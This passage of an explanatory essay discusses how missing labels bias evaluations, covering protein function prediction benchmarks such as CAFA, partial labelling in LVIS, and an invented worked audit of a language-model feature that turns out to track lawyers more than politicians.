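Choosing which items people label can further reduce the number of labels needed. Gao and colleagues tested their method on three datasets, including Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different chatbots. The method needed about 870 human labels to reach a confidence interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest alternative. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, its intervals also stay valid if the analyst checks the result after every label and stops once it is precise enough.

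*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the language model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can also affect how efficiently the human labels are used. Human labels are still necessary. Gao and colleagues point to evidence that different language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that a label is right. Correction also remains difficult when there are few expert labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods under this condition and found a trade-off between bias and variance.

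### Waiting for the next database release

People can label a sandal from a photograph, but finding out what a gene does may take months of laboratory work. Researchers who predict protein functions therefore often wait for curators to add new annotations. In the Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA), a challenge held roughly every three years, teams submit predictions and the organizers score them against experimental annotations that appear later.

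An analyst can test a feature in the same way by naming it with one release and checking its apparent false positives in the next. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 proteins that lack the relevant label, and 30 of them gain it within two years. Of 10,000 unlabelled proteins on which the feature is inactive, 30 also gain it. The rates are 3% and 0.3%, so the feature's activity seems to have predicted the new labels.

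But the tenfold difference could also arise because researchers studied the proteins that activate the feature ten times as much. Comparing only proteins that gained some other annotation in the same period would reduce this problem but not remove it. *A Resource of Quantitative Functional Annotation for Homo sapiens Genes* reports that newly annotated genes gained an average of only 3.1 terms, fewer than they might eventually receive.

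Few proteins have been tested this way. In *LAFA*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a server that repeats CAFA's test with each database release, about every eight weeks. Its trial used 7,401 proteins that gained experimental annotations between the September 2025 and March 2026 releases, about 1.3% of the more than 550,000 in Swiss-Prot. Researchers' interests determined which proteins these were. Phan and colleagues also note, citing Dessimoz and colleagues (2013), that a correct prediction counts as wrong if nobody confirms it in time.

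New annotations also differ in kind from old ones. *A critical assessment of Mus musculus gene function prediction* (Peña-Castillo, Tasan and colleagues, 2008) scored predictions for mouse genes both on a random set of hidden annotations and on annotations added over the next eight months, and the results differed markedly. Half of the new annotations came from sequence or structural similarity, compared with 9% of the hidden ones.

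The types of experiment that researchers run also vary by species. In *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity*, Thomas, Wood and colleagues (2012) describe the human gene *MAP4K2* and its mouse counterpart, whose sequences are 94% identical. A score based on experimental annotations put their functional similarity at only 5%, because experiments on the human gene had shown its role in a signalling pathway, while studies of mutant mice had found an effect on the transport of material inside cells. If researchers keep running the same kinds of experiment on each species, later annotation releases will have the same gaps.

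A stable score across releases is not good evidence that missing labels don't matter. Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, derive how F1 changes as annotations accumulate. Suppose a feature is active on 150 proteins, and 60 of these are among the 100 with a recorded function. Its F1 is 0.48. Curators then add the function to 50 more proteins:

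| Share of the 50 that activate the feature | New F1 |
|---|---|
| 60%, the same as before | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.50 |
| None | 0.40 |

F1 stays the same when the feature's recall on the new annotations is half the old F1, or 24% in this example. F1 could barely change even if the feature detects newly annotated cases much less often than previously annotated ones, so an analyst should report recall on the new annotations separately.

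Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from simulations and real data, that large-scale evaluations of function prediction are "meaningful and almost surprisingly reliable". But those evaluations score each prediction method across many proteins and functions, and an analyst naming one feature has no such average to rely on.

The fourth CAFA round had similar results. It compared 148 methods on 46,205 proteins as new annotations accumulated over five years. *On the state of protein function prediction* reports that the methods' rankings stayed stable in the traditional tests. The rankings were less stable, and the methods performed worse, on proteins that already had some annotations of the same general type and later gained more. This situation is common for features, because the proteins that activate them often have some annotations but not the relevant one. *Advances in protein function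 prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge* adds a test on unpublished annotations, which prevents leakage from the literature. However, the test still covers only proteins that researchers chose to study.

A later release of annotations rarely proves that a gene lacks a function. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* used data from 2010 to predict which human genes lacked a function, and counted a prediction as wrong if the gene had been annotated with that function by 2012. It treats the resulting error rates as lower bounds because genes without the annotation in 2012 may still have the function.

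Checking the literature resolves more cases than waiting for new annotations. Peña-Castillo and colleagues asked two experienced curators to check 36 of the study's highest-scoring new predictions. The curators judged 21 true or probably true and 9 wrong, and couldn't decide about 6, so precision was between 58% and 75%. Nine of the 21 already had strong published support that nobody had entered in the database. An analyst could do the same for a random sample of a feature's apparent false positives, although many little-studied genes would remain undecided.

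### Concepts with complete labels

Researchers can avoid missing labels by choosing concepts that a program can compute for every input. For example, a program can compute a word's first letter from its spelling and the position of every chess piece from the list of moves. If a feature that seems to track words starting with S also activates on "circus", the analyst knows this is a false positive and might suspect that the feature tracks the sound. If the feature stays inactive on "short", that is a false negative. One possible cause is what Klotz and colleagues call feature absorption, where a more specialized feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

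Complete labels would also let an analyst measure the bias directly. The analyst could name features using every label, hide 90% of the labels on rare words and 10% of those on common words, name the features again, and count how many names change. Oikarinen and colleagues' test deleted labels at random, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing more labels on rare words than on common ones.

The result would apply only to the concepts tested, and might understate the problem for others. A word has only one first letter, so "starts with S" and "starts with T" never overlap. Film concepts such as "heist" and "thriller" often overlap, which makes it easier to mistake a well-labeled concept for the one the feature tracks. We also couldn't use letter labels, even perfect ones, to check whether another feature tracks award winners.

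Even with complete labels, choosing the best match from thousands of features raises the score. Klotz and colleagues found that larger autoencoders score higher partly because of this, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

LVIS, a collection of photographs with more than a thousand object categories, checks each category in only some of its images. For "teapot", annotators looked for every teapot in some images and confirmed that others had none. All other images count as unknown for teapots and are left out of that category's evaluation. With labels like these, researchers can test features against concepts that no simple program can compute, without labelling every image for every category.

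Precision measured on such a subset doesn't carry over to the whole collection. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of images with a teapot and 2% of those without. If half the images in the subset have teapots, its precision there is 97%. If only 1% of all images do, its overall precision is 23%. The analyst can calculate the overall precision from the two activation rates and the share of all images that have teapots, as long as the labelled images in each group are typical of that group.

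Scores for two concepts can come from different images, as in Network Dissection. An analyst needs images checked for both teapots and kettles to find out which of the two a feature tracks.

### A worked audit of a language-model feature

In this invented example, auditors want to know what a feature in a language model tracks. They collect the names of 10,000 different people from a large body of text and insert each name into the same template sentence. The feature is active on 1,000 of the names. An automated method has labeled it a "politician" feature, using a database that records a main occupation for some of these people.

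The auditors first check coverage by activation:

| Activation | Names | With a recorded occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest 200 | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Other active names | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Inactive | 9,000 | 5,400 (60%) |

The names that activate the feature most strongly have the fewest records, so the explanation depends mainly on names that activate it more weakly. Of the 440 people whose names activate the feature and who have a recorded occupation, 256 are politicians and 120 are lawyers.

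Next, the auditors use Wikipedia page views to divide the active names into 400 famous people and 600 obscure ones. The database has occupations for 340 of the famous people, including 240 politicians and 50 lawyers, and for 100 of the obscure ones, including 16 politicians and 70 lawyers. Weighting each group by its full size puts lawyers ahead, but this assumes that occupation doesn't affect coverage among equally famous people. Politicians may well get database entries more easily than lawyers.

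The auditors therefore draw a random quarter of the 560 active names without a record: 40 from the strongest 200 and 100 from the rest. Labellers who can't see the activations look up each person and write down an occupation in their own words. This lets them report occupations that the database has no category for. They find 36 lawyers and 2 politicians among the 40, and 75 lawyers and 10 politicians among the 100. The number of lawyers is then

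120 + 160 × 36/40 + 400 × 75/100 = 564

| Share of active names | Lawyers | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks dropped | 27% | 58% |
| Blanks counted as negatives | 12% | 26% |
| Reweighted by page views | 48% | 38% |
| Worst-case bounds | 12% to 68% | 26% to 82% |
| With the fresh sample | 56% | 30% |
| 95% interval for the fresh sample | 53% to 60% | 28% to 33% |

Each person in the sample represents four people. If the labellers had not found an occupation for seven people in the sample, the auditors would have to widen each occupation's range by 2.8 points.

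To estimate recall, the auditors also label a random sample of 180 of the 3,600 inactive names without a record, and find 9 lawyers and 3 politicians. The database already lists 162 lawyers and 300 politicians among the inactive names. Excluding names without a record gave an F1 of 0.33 for "lawyer" and 0.51 for "politician". The new labels raise the score for "lawyer" to 0.59 and lower the score for "politician" to 0.37. Recall for lawyers is about 62%, but because this estimate relies on only nine lawyers in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 71%.

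"Lawyer" is the better description of the feature, especially for strong activations. Of the 200 names that activate it most strongly, 82% belong to lawyers, compared with half of the other names that activate it. The feature might still respond to something else that lawyers' names have in common, such as appearing often in court reports. The auditors can test this by introducing the same unfamiliar name as a lawyer in one text and a dentist in another, then adding a court case to both.
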